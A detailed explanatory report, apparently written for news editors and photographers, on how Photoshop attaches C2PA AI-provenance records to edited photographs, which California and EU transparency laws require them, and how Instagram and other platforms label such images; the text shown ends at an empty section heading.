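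The Contextual Task Bar also has a Remove button, which uses the generative removal model. According to CreativePro, Photoshop receives three variations from the model but shows the user only one. A photographer who recognizes Generative Fill by the variations it offers might mistake the single result for an ordinary repair.

Slimp, a newspaper trainer, was worried about the task bar well before the Times's email. In *New tools in Photoshop elicit warning* (December 2023), he showed readers of a newspaper trade publication how a few clicks in the task bar could turn a soccer ball into an American football. He thought such tools could be useful in advertisements but would never suggest using them on news pictures.

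Find Distractions, a function of the Remove tool, shows more clearly what it will delete. It produces a colour-coded list of things such as poles and vehicles and highlights each one in the picture, as the Adobe community manager MeredithStotzner explains in *General Distractions Removal in Photoshop Desktop (Beta)* (2026). The highlights don't show how the software will fill the gaps. Its "Spots and Dust" category could also mislead a news photographer, because it refers to marks on the ground, which belong to the scene, rather than dust on the sensor. For sensor dust, PhotoshopCAFE's *How to Clean Up a Photo in Photoshop* recommends the spot detection in Camera Raw.

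Quick Compare, another addition in version 28.0, shows the edited picture beside the starting image. This can help a photographer notice that a face has changed, but a generated repair to a patch of sky would look the same as a copied one.

In August 2026, when Digital Camera World asked for a single switch to turn off all of Photoshop's generative tools, users had to adjust each tool separately. The November release notes do not list such a switch among the new features. A photographer therefore has to set the Remove tool's Mode menu to "Generative AI off" before the first repair, because the finished picture may not show which method Auto used.

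## How does an AI record get into a photograph's file?

Photoshop adds an AI record when a photographer uses a generative tool on a picture and then exports it. Adobe says this happens automatically and that users cannot turn it off, and a published test of Photoshop 2027 supports this for Generative Fill. The evidence is weaker for tools that are less obviously generative. Several users have found records on pictures they say they made without AI, and Adobe has admitted that Photoshop sometimes left out credentials it should have added.

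### What a C2PA manifest contains

A C2PA record is a manifest, a small package of signed data. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes how a program builds one. The program first writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as what an edit did. It then lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim so that others can check it.

According to C2PA's guidance for developers, every standard manifest needs at least one assertion about actions. This assertion has to show whether the program created the file from nothing or opened an existing one. If a photographer opens a camera file in Photoshop, the manifest should include an "opened" action. The program can list later edits as further actions.

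An action can also have a digital source type, a standard term for how the content was made. Programmers must choose one of C2PA's own terms or one from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, according to docs.rs' software library documentation, *c2pa 0.79.4*. The IPTC term is `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` for a wholly generated image and `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` for a real photograph with generated parts. A platform can use these terms to distinguish an invented scene from a repaired one.

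Suppose a photographer opens a picture of a street march and uses the Remove tool, with generative AI on, to take out a traffic cone. A simplified manifest for the exported file might look like this:

```
Program:       Adobe Photoshop 28.0
Assertions
  Ingredient:  march.jpg, the photograph as first opened
  Action:      opened march.jpg
  Action:      edited with generative AI
               model: Adobe Firefly
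               time: 20 November 2026, 14:05
               source type: compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia
  File hash:   7c1e...a94b
Claim:         a hash of each assertion above
Signature:     made with Adobe's signing certificate
```

The example is invented, and a real manifest has more technical detail and may arrange it differently.

The file hash ties the manifest to one exact file. It is a short string of characters that a program calculates from all the file's data except the part where the manifest will go. If someone later brightens a single pixel, the calculation gives a different string, and a checking program reports that the file and the manifest no longer match. An unofficial guide, imgkey's *hard bindings vs soft bindings*, contrasts this with a looser method that uses a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's appearance and still works after moderate changes.

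The claim protects the assertions in the same way. If someone changed the source type in the example to hide the generative edit, that assertion would no longer match its hash in the claim. If they then changed the hash to match, the signature would fail, as imgkey's *c2pa manifest structure* explains.

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is accurate. If a fault in Photoshop made it log a generative edit that never happened, the signature on that false record would still be valid.

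The record also gives little idea of how much of the picture changed. Adobe's list of possible details includes a unique identifier for each use of generative AI, but not the location or size of the edit. The C2PA library has a field for the regions an action changed. If Adobe filled it in, an editor could see whether a model had changed a patch of sky or someone's face.

### Adobe's rule for automatic records

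According to the labeling FAQ on Adobe's help site, Adobe's programs attach C2PA metadata to a file in the background when someone uses a "qualifying" generative AI tool to create or modify content. Traditional AI features do not trigger this. Users cannot turn off this metadata for qualifying content, and Adobe cites new transparency laws as the reason.

Adobe's FAQ does not define "qualifying" or list the tools that count. The word may just reflect the wording of the laws, or it may exclude some generative tools. This ambiguity matters most for tools that photographers may not realize are generative, such as Photoshop's Denoise filter. A photographer can't tell from the FAQ whether using Denoise adds a record.

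Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*, a help page for its business products, also applies the rule to supported third-party models that people use within Adobe's programs. An edit made in Photoshop with OpenAI's GPT Image 2 should therefore get a record. An edit made with the Remove tool's downloadable model should get one too, since Adobe mentions no exception for models that run on the user's own computer.

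### Could a selection tool add an AI record?

In the extract on Slashdot, Roth says that automated selection may now count as AI, which has left some doubt about Adobe's rule. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* takes this to mean that photographers can't be sure which tools don't add a label.

Adobe's statement is the better evidence for now, because the company writes the software and the FAQ directly addresses what triggers a record. Roth's remark is mainly about which tools count as AI, and the extract does not describe a case in which a selection added a record. A test would be better than either statement, since software does not always do what its maker intends.

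A fairly simple test could check Adobe's statement. Someone could open a camera file that has no C2PA data, export three JPEGs, and inspect each file: one unedited, one with a person selected using Select Subject and brightened, and one edited with Generative Fill. If the brightened copy had an AI record and the unedited copy did not, Adobe's statement would be wrong for Select Subject. If only the Generative Fill copy had one, the statement would hold for Select Subject in that version of Photoshop.

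Adobe could also help by publishing a full list of qualifying tools, particularly for unclear cases such as Enhance Edge. Photographers would then know what the company intends, though they would still need tests to know whether Photoshop works as listed.

### When the automatic records began

Adobe's gradual rollout of automatic records in August 2026 covered Creative Cloud, the collection of programs that includes Photoshop, as well as Firefly and the company's document and business software. Work created or edited with generative AI before the August release has no automatic record unless the program was already adding one, as Adobe says Firefly's website was.

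Photoshop was probably already adding some records before August. Users were complaining in March about records they could not turn off, although in April Adobe's *Content Credentials overview* (2026) still mentioned automatic credentials only for content from Firefly and its programming interfaces, which let other software use its models.

Adobe's release notes also point to an earlier start. In a 2026 update before the August rollout, Adobe fixed a bug that had kept Content Credentials off work generated from non-English prompts, which suggests Photoshop was already supposed to add them. The note might refer only to people who had turned credentials on, but it does not mention that condition.

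### The optional editing history

Photographers can choose to add much more information than the automatic record contains. In its August guide to Lightroom Classic, the desktop version of Lightroom, Adobe (2026) says they can include their name, social media accounts and the editing tools they used. They can attach this information to the file, publish it to a public Adobe cloud service, or do both. With a cloud copy, the credentials can be recovered if a website strips them from the file, but this option is less private because the copy may appear when someone searches for a similar picture.

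If this history lists only a crop and a change of exposure, it supports a news photographer's account of how they edited the picture. Some cameras, including the Leica M11-P and the Nikon Z9, can start the history when the photographer takes the picture.

An older Adobe instruction page makes it easier to confuse this history with the automatic record. *Secure your image's attribution and history data with Content Credentials* tells Photoshop users that choosing "None" leaves credentials out of the exported image. That is now misleading for a picture with a generative edit.

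Lightroom users have had the same problem. One turned Content Credentials off, used Generative Remove and still found an AI label in the exported photographs. According to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction*, a moderator on Adobe's forum replied that this was by design.

The record can also come from a program used earlier. Adobe's software is meant to preserve existing C2PA metadata as a file moves between programs, and when a user combines several images, the new file keeps the history of each. A photographer who removes something with a generative tool in Lightroom and then finishes the picture in Photoshop may therefore find an AI record in the file even without using such a tool in Photoshop.

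### A test of Photoshop 2027

Brinsa tested whether the preferences in Photoshop 2027 could keep the AI record out of a file. He edited with Generative Fill, set both credential settings to None, and exported in several formats. Every JPEG, PNG and WebP file carried the record. Only a BMP file did not, because that old format has nowhere to store it. Photoshop warned him only during export, after he had made the edit.

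This is good evidence that the None setting does not prevent the record, since even one file with a record would show that, and it agrees with what Adobe says. The BMP file, which has no record, shows that a missing record does not prove that a photographer avoided generative AI.

The test is less informative about the Times's concern that photographers might use generative AI without noticing, because anyone who uses Generative Fill knows they are generating something. Brinsa does not describe comparing the result with an unedited export, or with a dust repair made by the Remove tool in Auto mode. He also does not say whether the record described his picture as wholly generated or only modified, a detail that might help explain the wording of the Times's email.

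### Tests of Photoshop 2026

Users who tested Photoshop 2026 got mixed results. Some of the tests are in replies to *Will Content Credentials ever be optional?* (LiquidFractal, 2026), a complaint on Adobe's forum. In March, a forum expert called ThioJoe generated content with Generative Fill and exported it with Content Credentials disabled. The exported PNG showed no credentials, and ThioJoe found nothing unusual in its header data.

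In April, ThioJoe found a document that did produce a record. Deleting every layer and adding a blank white one made no difference. ThioJoe couldn't work out what had triggered the record, since using Generative Fill alone still didn't produce one.

Another expert, Johan Elzenga, tried a similar test in June while answering ahweber (2026), in *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on ALL exports*. Using version 27.8 on a Mac, Elzenga removed something from an image with Generative Remove and chose Export As. A prompt about Content Credentials appeared, and Elzenga was able to refuse them.

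Photoshop might have treated fully AI-generated images differently from partial edits, which would explain these results. Brinsa found a notice in Photoshop 2026 that the program applies credentials automatically when a user places a fully AI-generated image in a document. If Photoshop required a record only for such images before August, users could have chosen whether to record edits made with Generative Fill and Generative Remove, as ThioJoe and Elzenga found. The ThioJoe document that didn't allow this choice might then have contained a fully generated image at some point. Adobe has not confirmed this guess.

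ThioJoe and Elzenga ran their tests before the August rollout, so their results may not apply to the current updates of Photoshop 2026. Adobe's rule now covers edits as well as whole images, and the company does not limit it to the 2027 release. Generative Fill therefore probably adds a record in an up-to-date copy of Photoshop 2026. Repeating Brinsa's test in version 27.11 would take a few minutes and show whether it does.

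### Records that users cannot explain

Some users say Photoshop has added AI records to work made without AI. One, ahweber, complained that the program was adding credentials to every export and naming Adobe Firefly as the source, whether or not AI was used. LiquidFractal, who refuses to use Firefly for ethical reasons, found the same attribution on a piece of digital art.

These complaints began well before 2026. In February 2025, the photographer tgweber described an accusation from one of the sites they supplied with pictures (*Finding Firefly Data with ExifTool*, 2025). Adobe information in some of the files apparently showed that a Firefly tool had retouched them, but tgweber denied using Firefly.

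Brinsa describes a more recent case, which a professional photographer posted about in November. Instagram had started to label the photographer's client work as AI-generated, although the pictures came straight from camera files. When the photographer exported them from Photoshop 2026, a message appeared that an AI-generated image had been used. Of these cases, this is the closest to the Times's situation, and it happened in a release that the newspaper still allows.

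Such records have at least three ordinary explanations, and the most likely one for photographers is the Remove tool. D Fosse, another expert on Adobe's forum, pointed out that the tool can use Firefly if its settings allow it, and that using Firefly triggers credentials. Photoshop had offered the tool's Auto mode for about four months when tgweber wrote. A user who says "I didn't use AI" may mean only that they never typed a prompt.

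A record can also come from a file the user placed in the document. LiquidFractal had made the artwork with a ready-made template, called a mockup, that contained smart objects, which are layers that hold other files. Another forum member asked whether AI had been used in those files. If the template's designer had used a generated image, its record might have carried over into the artwork. LiquidFractal did not answer in the thread, so this remains a possibility.

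The third explanation is that the user added AI content and later deleted it. According to D Fosse, Photoshop records the use of a generative tool but does not check whether the result is still in the picture. ThioJoe's blank white layer supports this. In April, D Fosse wrote that Photoshop detects AI use because Adobe's servers do all the processing. That is out of date, because since May the Remove tool has been able to generate content on the user's own computer.

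ahweber objected that a file should not count as AI once the AI content is gone, any more than a box still contains a ball after someone has taken it out. The objection is reasonable if readers treat the record as a description of the finished picture. As a history of the file, the record is still correct. For a newspaper the difference is important, because a photographer who tries a generative repair, dislikes it and deletes it could submit an honest photograph with an AI record. Starting again from the camera file would be safer than deleting the layer.

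These explanations do not rule out a fault in Photoshop. In *Adobe's AI gaslighting*, a forum discussion among digital artists, one user saw an unexplained AI notice on a single image from a series and could not remember doing anything differently. That suggests something about that file triggered the notice, but the cause could be a forgotten edit or a bug. Elzenga could not reproduce ahweber's problem, but a fault might affect only some computers or documents.

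The forum experts are experienced users, and Brinsa notes that no Adobe employee joined the discussion he read. For now, the reports of false records come from users and are unconfirmed. A convincing demonstration would start with a camera file that has no C2PA data, produce an AI record without any generative tool, and list every step so that other people could repeat it.

### Records that are missing

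Adobe said in its notes for the update after version 27.7 that Photoshop had not been applying Content Credentials when people wrote prompts in languages other than English or used non-English builds. It added that work created in non-English builds of versions 27.2 to 27.7 could lack credentials. A photographer using the French build of version 27.5 could therefore have generated part of a picture and exported it with no record. Installing the later update would not add a record to a file already sent.

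Two more confirmed faults affected credentials in Photoshop 2026. Version 27.9.1, released in July, fixed a problem that removed the C2PA signing from TIFF files during editing. Version 27.10 fixed a metadata conflict in signed pictures from Lightroom Classic, though Adobe did not explain what the conflict did to the record.

Another complaint, posted in May, had no replies and is still unconfirmed. Mike-Outh (2026) wrote in *Latest Photoshop doesn't work Content Credentials feature* that Adobe's own checking service could no longer verify JPEG files exported from Photoshop 27.6.0 with credentials. If this is accurate, an editor could have received a genuine record that failed the check.

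People can also remove a record on purpose. ThioJoe reported that deleting one section of a PNG file's header with a free tool seemed to get rid of the AI tag, though D Fosse described the tag as tamper-proof and impossible to remove. The signature makes it hard to change a record undetected but does not stop someone from deleting the whole manifest. An editor who finds no AI record therefore can't conclude that a photographer used no generative AI, especially if the file dates from before August 2026.

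## Why can the AI record not be switched off?

Adobe says it can't let users turn off the AI record because of new transparency laws, and names California's AI Transparency Act and the EU AI Act. This is largely correct for California. Since 30 September 2026, the state's act has required a hidden record on almost any picture that a generative tool alters, apparently even if the tool only removed a speck of dust. The EU act has an exception for standard editing, which probably covers removing dust but not removing a person. In August, when Adobe began adding the records automatically, neither law clearly required them on photographs edited with existing tools.

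### Who must comply with California's act

California passed the act in 2024 as Senate Bill 942 and has amended it twice. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed its start from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026. Senate Bill 1000 then rewrote the rules on hidden records and took effect on 30 September 2026. Descriptions of the act written before October are therefore out of date on some points that matter to photographers.

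The law's current text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. Before SB 1000, the law covered a system only if it also had more than a million monthly visitors or users. Adobe makes Firefly and offers it to the public in Photoshop, so both versions almost certainly apply to it.

Under the act, a company that licenses its system to another must also notify the licensee of its obligations. If the licensee modifies the system so that it no longer complies, the licensee must fix it or stop using it. This may be one reason Adobe's automatic records extend to other companies' models, such as OpenAI's GPT Image 2.

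The software company, not the photographer, must add the record. The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue the company for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A fault left uncorrected for 30 days could therefore cost the company $150,000, plus the other side's legal fees.

### What the hidden record must contain

The act calls the record a latent disclosure, meaning it is present in the file but not easily noticed. The record must give the provider's name, the name and version of the AI system, the time and date, and a unique identifier. SB 1000 added a requirement to state whether the system created or altered the content. From 2029 the record must also show whether the system is mainly an assistive technology for disabled people.

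Adobe's list of what its record may contain follows these requirements closely, so the company probably designed the record with California's law in mind. Adobe also offers a free Inspect page for checking files, and the act requires providers to make such a tool available.

The act does not require the location or size of the edit, which Adobe's list also leaves out.

Adobe's record may be easier to remove than the act allows. The act requires it to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", but ThioJoe, a user who tested Photoshop 2026, apparently removed one from a PNG file with a free tool. Adobe has some protection because the duty applies only as far as is technically feasible. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of SB 1000, noted that screenshots and file compression can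 also strip watermarks fairly easily.

### Created and altered pictures

The original act, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), did not clearly require a hidden record on an edited photograph. Providers had to offer users an optional visible disclosure for content "created or altered" by their systems, but the hidden record was compulsory for AI-generated content "created by" those systems. The difference in wording between the two neighbouring clauses suggests that lawmakers meant the hidden record to cover less.

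On that reading, a real photograph repaired with generative AI needed no record in August or September 2026. But the original act required the record to name the system that "created or altered" the content, which would be odd if altered content never needed a record. Adobe had good reason to be cautious, though it could probably have defended a narrower approach.

SB 1000 removed most of the doubt. The hidden record now applies to images "created or altered, except by minor modification". The minor modifications are:

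- changes to brightness, contrast or colour
- sharpening
- saturating
- file resizing
- scaling
- cropping
- file format conversions
- "denoising and removal of background noise in audio"

Neither dust removal nor object removal is on the list. The list seems to be complete, because the definition begins with "means". In the same section, the definition of a capture device uses "including, but not limited to" before its examples, so the drafters knew how to write an open list.

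Two of California's exemptions are unclear for photographers. The words "in audio" may apply to denoising as well as background noise, in which case AI noise reduction in a photograph would not be exempt. "Scaling" may include AI enlargement, in which case California would not require a record of it, though World Press Photo disqualifies pictures enlarged with AI.

These exemptions may explain why Adobe refers to "qualifying" tools and content in its FAQ. If so, some uses of AI enlargement or noise reduction might not add a record.

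### The EU's duty to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format, so that it is detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty covers images, audio, video and text, and applies to companies based outside the EU if they put their systems on the EU market. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but the article does not require C2PA, so Adobe chose that method itself.

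The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's Q&A, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems that were on the market before 2 August. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The postponement came very late. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Adobe would have had to prepare for the August date well before then.

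Adobe had until 2 December to mark the output of generative tools that were already in Photoshop 2026 before August, so the EU did not yet require those marks when the Times sent its email. It is less clear which deadline applied to Photoshop 2027, which Adobe released in November. Adobe had to mark its output from the day of release if it counts as a new system, but had until 2 December if it counts as an update to an existing one. Both dates have passed, so the difference no longer matters for new edits.

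### The exception for standard editing

The EU duty does not apply when an AI system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or when it does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. The act does not define standard editing. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give examples but are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

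The European Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July, but they were to apply only after formal adoption in all languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). That step now seems to be complete or nearly so. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages.

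According to the law firm Covington's summary of the May 2026 draft guidelines, noise reduction and minor colour adjustments would be exempt from marking, but removing an object, altering a face or colourizing a black-and-white picture would require it. Two unofficial summaries of the final version, PhotoWorkout's *The EU’s Final AI-Label Rules Are Here* and the *AI labelling guide*, treat dust removal as exempt. Their agreement is reasonable evidence that the final guidelines exempt it, although the official wording would be stronger evidence.

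Whether a generative dust repair needs a mark is better judged by what the edit does to the picture, although PhotoWorkout's contrast between standard and generative editing could suggest that the repair always needs one. Article 50(2) applies only to systems that generate or manipulate content, so if using such a system always ruled out the exception, the exception would almost never apply.

The academic paper *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) gives another reason not to rely on the method alone. It uses automatic dust removal as an example of the blurry line between processing and manipulation. It also notes that image sensors usually record only one of three colours at each pixel, so software has to estimate the other two. A rule requiring a mark on every estimated pixel would cover nearly every digital photograph.

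The EU also has a code of practice on marking AI content. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, have assessed it as adequate, so companies that sign can rely on it to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way and may get more requests for information. The code is voluntary and deals with how to meet the duty, so it should not create a duty to mark edits that the act exempts. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), which compares the act, the guidelines and the code, likewise treats manipulation as in scope only if it goes beyond standard editing.

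### A dust spot and a bystander

Suppose a photographer uses a generative tool to remove a speck of sensor dust from a clear sky in one picture and a bystander from the edge of a street march in another. The two laws would probably apply as follows.

| Law | Dust spot | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2 August to 29 September 2026 | Unclear, probably no record required | Unclear, probably no record required |
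| California, from 30 September 2026 | Record apparently required | Record required |
| EU, once the marking duty applies to the tool | Probably exempt | Mark required |

The current rules clearly cover removing the bystander. California requires a record because the system altered the photograph and removing a person is not a minor modification. The EU requires a mark because the edit changes what the picture shows about who was there. A photographer might argue that a blurred figure in the background did not affect the meaning of the march, but that would be a weak defence for a company that omitted the mark.

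The *AI labelling guide* exempts blurring a face and hiding something already in the shot, but these edits differ from a generative removal. Viewers can tell that a blurred face has been hidden, while pavement generated to replace a removed object looks like part of the street.

The laws differ on the dust spot. An EU regulator would probably accept that repairing a clear sky is standard editing. California has no general exception for harmless edits, so the photographer's good reason for the repair makes no difference. Adobe could try to argue that the repair is only "a change to brightness, contrast, or color", but that argument would exempt almost every edit, including the removal of the bystander, because every edit changes the colour of some pixels.

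The answer under EU law could also depend on where the dust is. If the speck covered someone's eye and the model drew a new eye, the edit would have altered a face, even though the photographer meant only to clean the picture. Adobe would then find it much harder to call the result standard editing.

### Could Adobe offer a switch?

Adobe could not let users switch off the hidden record for edits that the laws cover, because California requires the provider to include it. The original act let users choose whether to add a visible disclosure but gave them no choice about the hidden one. SB 1000 removed the requirement to offer the visible option. The bill's author, Senator Becker, had warned that visible labels could imply "that unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect".

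The EU act has the same effect, because providers must ensure that their systems mark the output. China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, also require providers to put a label in the file's metadata. Users in China can ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, but they cannot opt out of the metadata label.

Adobe might be able to leave the record off exempt edits, such as dust repairs in the EU, but California's act makes this difficult. The act applies to any image that a covered company's system alters, and its wording is not limited to pictures edited in the state. Read literally, it covers a dust repair made in Paris. It is uncertain whether California could enforce the act that far away, but a single worldwide rule avoids the problem.

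The software would also need to identify which edits are exempt. The Remove tool receives the area the photographer painted, but not the reason for the edit. Adobe could probably build software to distinguish dust from people, since Find Distractions already sorts objects into categories. But if the software misclassified a distant person as dust, the file would lack a record that both laws require. Neither law has an obvious penalty for an unnecessary record, so Adobe has a strong incentive to add too many, and the burden falls mostly on the photographer.

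### Records that the law may not require

Photoshop reportedly keeps the AI record even after a photographer tries a generative repair and then deletes it. This is where Adobe is most likely to be doing more than the current rules require. California's duty applies to content that the system created or altered, and the EU act concerns a system's output. If the photographer deletes the generated layer and nothing from it remains, the exported photograph fits neither description.

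Adobe could fix this by checking the layers before export, but the check would not always be simple. If the photographer had merged the generated pixels into another layer, deleting the original generative layer would not remove them. Keeping the record in doubtful cases is understandable, but these two laws would allow Adobe to drop it when Photoshop can establish that nothing generated remains.

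Neither law requires an AI record on a photograph edited only with non-generative tools. If users' reports of such records are accurate, the cause is a fault or an old record in the file.

### The publisher's separate duty

Article 50(4) of the EU act has a separate rule for deepfakes, which the act defines broadly enough to include a manipulated image of a real event if it would falsely appear authentic. The person or organization that used the AI must tell viewers about the manipulation, and Adobe's metadata does not meet this requirement. A news photograph with a bystander removed might fall under this rule if it foreseeably reached EU readers, as pictures on the Times's website do.

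It is less clear who would have to make the disclosure if a contributing photographer had edited the picture. Under the Commission's guidelines, an organization is responsible when freelancers operate an AI system on its behalf and under its control, but not when it commissions work without deciding whether or how the contractor uses AI. The Times forbids generative AI on news photographs, so the paper could argue that a photographer who used AI had acted outside the paper's authority. The photographer might then be responsible, since the act treats freelance work as a professional activity.

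## What happens when a platform or a reader sees the label?

A reader sees an AI label only if a platform finds the AI record in a picture's file and chooses to display it. Platforms do this inconsistently, and Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, has changed its label several times since 2024. Experiments suggest that a label can make people somewhat less willing to believe the labelled item. They did not test whether one labelled photograph could make readers lose trust in a newspaper, which would be a much larger effect.

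### From the exported file to the screen

Photoshop adds no visible label. Each platform decides whether to show one, so the same file may be labeled on one site but not on another. Adobe refers users who find an unexpected label to the platform's support pages.

Suppose a contributing photographer uses a generative tool to remove a speck of dust from a picture of a street march, and the exported JPEG contains an AI record. On the newspaper's own website, readers see a label only if the newspaper adds one. If the paper or the photographer posts the same file on Instagram, Instagram may find the record and label the post. If a reader posts a screenshot instead, the record is missing, because a screenshot is a new file. TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'* pointed out in 2024 that people could use screenshots to get fake images past the check.

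A platform can also read the record without telling anyone. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator, which investigates online deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

### Meta's labels in 2024

In May 2024, Meta began labelling a wider range of AI content, using the words "Made with AI". The Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, had recommended labelling misleading altered media instead of removing it. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) explains that the company added the label when it detected industry-standard signs of AI in an image or when users disclosed that they had used AI.

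Photographers were complaining before the end of the month. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) showed a labelled street scene in front of the Galata Tower in Istanbul. Removing a speck of dust from it with Generative Fill had been enough to trigger the label. The photographer Peter Yan asked Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, why a picture of Mount Fuji had the same label.

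The Galata Tower picture is very close to the case that worries the Times. A model had made a few of its pixels, and the software correctly detected the use of AI. But a reader who sees "Made with AI" on a street scene will probably think the street is invented.

Instagram said only that it used "industry-standard indicators", so photographers could not look up which edits to avoid. PetaPixel tested Photoshop's tools to find out which ones triggered the label in *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024).

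In July 2024 Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info". It said the old labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations", according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*. In a case study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta said it had found that even minor AI edits produced the old label, which surprised many creators.

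"AI info" was a fairer description of a repaired photograph than "Made with AI", but it gave readers less information about a wholly generated image, since both now had the same label. The Verge's report, *Instagram's 'Made with AI' label swapped out for 'AI info'* (2024), traced the original problem to the metadata that programs such as Photoshop write and to how platforms interpret it, but changing the wording did not fix either one.

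That September, Meta kept the label visible on content that an AI tool had generated, but moved it into a menu for content that someone had only edited with AI. The company said this would "better reflect the extent of AI used", The Verge reported in *Facebook and Instagram are making AI labels less prominent on edited content* (2024). A reader would now have to open the menu to learn about either the dust repair in Istanbul or the removal of a person from a crowd.

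### Instagram and Facebook in late 2026

Until December 2026, Meta required users to label realistic AI video and audio, but not AI images. Its software could still label an image when it detected signs of AI. On 2 December, Meta extended the requirement to images that people could reasonably mistake for real photographs.

Minor AI edits, such as beauty filters, background blur and colour correction, are exempt from Instagram's AI labelling rules, according to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*, which summarizes Meta's policy pages. Dust removal is not among the examples, though it would be odd to treat it more strictly than a beauty filter.

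The exemption may not help a photographer much, because it concerns what users must disclose, and Instagram can also add the label automatically when it finds signs of AI in the file. If Instagram relies on Adobe's record alone, it cannot tell an exempt dust repair from the removal of a bystander, because the record does not include the edit's location or size.

A mistaken flag could also mean that fewer people see a news picture. Instagram stops recommending a realistic AI post that lacks a label, although existing followers can still see it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that the user can add the label or ask for a review. KBY Technologies says most reviews should finish within a few days, but a news picture may be old by then. A newspaper in a hurry would be tempted to accept an AI label on a real photograph, particularly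 since Meta says the label itself does not reduce a post's reach.

Instagram now warns users before they post a file with signs of AI. They can tap the warning to see the signals and, when available, the tool that added them. A newspaper's social media editor could use this to find an unexpected record before the public does.

Instagram has also introduced a label for pictures that it can verify came from a camera. Lacsina writes in *Posting AI images on Facebook or Instagram?* that a picture can keep this label after cropping or a change of brightness. KBY Technologies reports that for now the label covers only pictures taken with Instagram's own camera. This limits its use to photojournalists, since a photograph from a professional camera would not qualify.

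### Recent reports of mislabelled photographs

In September 2026, users complained that Instagram was putting an "AI Content" label on images they had made without generative AI, while failing to label AI-generated ones. gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), a summary of a Verge report, says that some of the labels followed minor edits in the design program Canva, such as removing a background. Ainauten's *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* summarizes the same report, and Qué!'s *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026) made similar claims on the same day. The three pages should probably count as one piece of evidence, and none gives an error rate.

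The cause is unclear. Instagram may have misread the files, or Canva may have written an AI marker into them. The second explanation would resemble the client work Brinsa described, where the AI notice first appeared in Photoshop 2026. Instagram's label on the client work also suggests that the platform still visibly labels some photographs that started in a camera, despite the 2024 decision to move the label for edited content into a menu.

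Instagram said in December that its systems "may not always get this right". Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects the stricter enforcement to produce more false positives.

### LinkedIn and Google

The best evidence on LinkedIn and on YouTube, which Google owns, comes from two audits by Indicator. For the first, in October 2025, its reporters published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate for images, correctly labelling 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generative tools.

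The results had improved in some respects by March 2026. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models, according to the IPTC. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube failed to recognize some Meta AI images that Instagram recognized. Meta AI marks its images with the IPTC's source-type term in ordinary photo metadata, so other platforms may not check there.

None of this shows that LinkedIn or YouTube would label a news photograph with a small generative repair. The first audit used AI images and videos, and a platform might treat a modified photograph differently. The audit also did not cover Google's search results. Someone could test this on a given platform by posting two copies of a camera photograph, one with a generative dust repair and one without.

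### Whether readers notice the label

Meta has published figures on how people used the "AI info" label between 1 and 29 October 2024. It counted a view each time the label appeared on a screen, and an action when someone interacted with the label, such as by clicking to learn more. The last column shows the number of views per action.

| Platform | Label views | Label actions | Views for each action |
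|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | over 1 trillion | over 60 million | about 17,000 |
| Facebook | over 380 billion | over 26 million | about 15,000 |
| Threads | over 150 million | over 480,000 | about 300 |

Very few views on Instagram or Facebook led to a click. People may still have noticed the label, since someone can read and understand two words without clicking. But a view means only that the app displayed the label, not that anyone read it.

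The figures are also a poor guide to edited photographs. Meta had just moved the label for edited content into a menu, where readers are presumably less likely to find it than next to the account name. Meta also warned that the count might miss some of that content.

Threads users acted on the label about 50 times as often per view as Instagram users did. Meta does not explain why, but the app's layout or its users' interests could account for the difference.

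### What experiments have found

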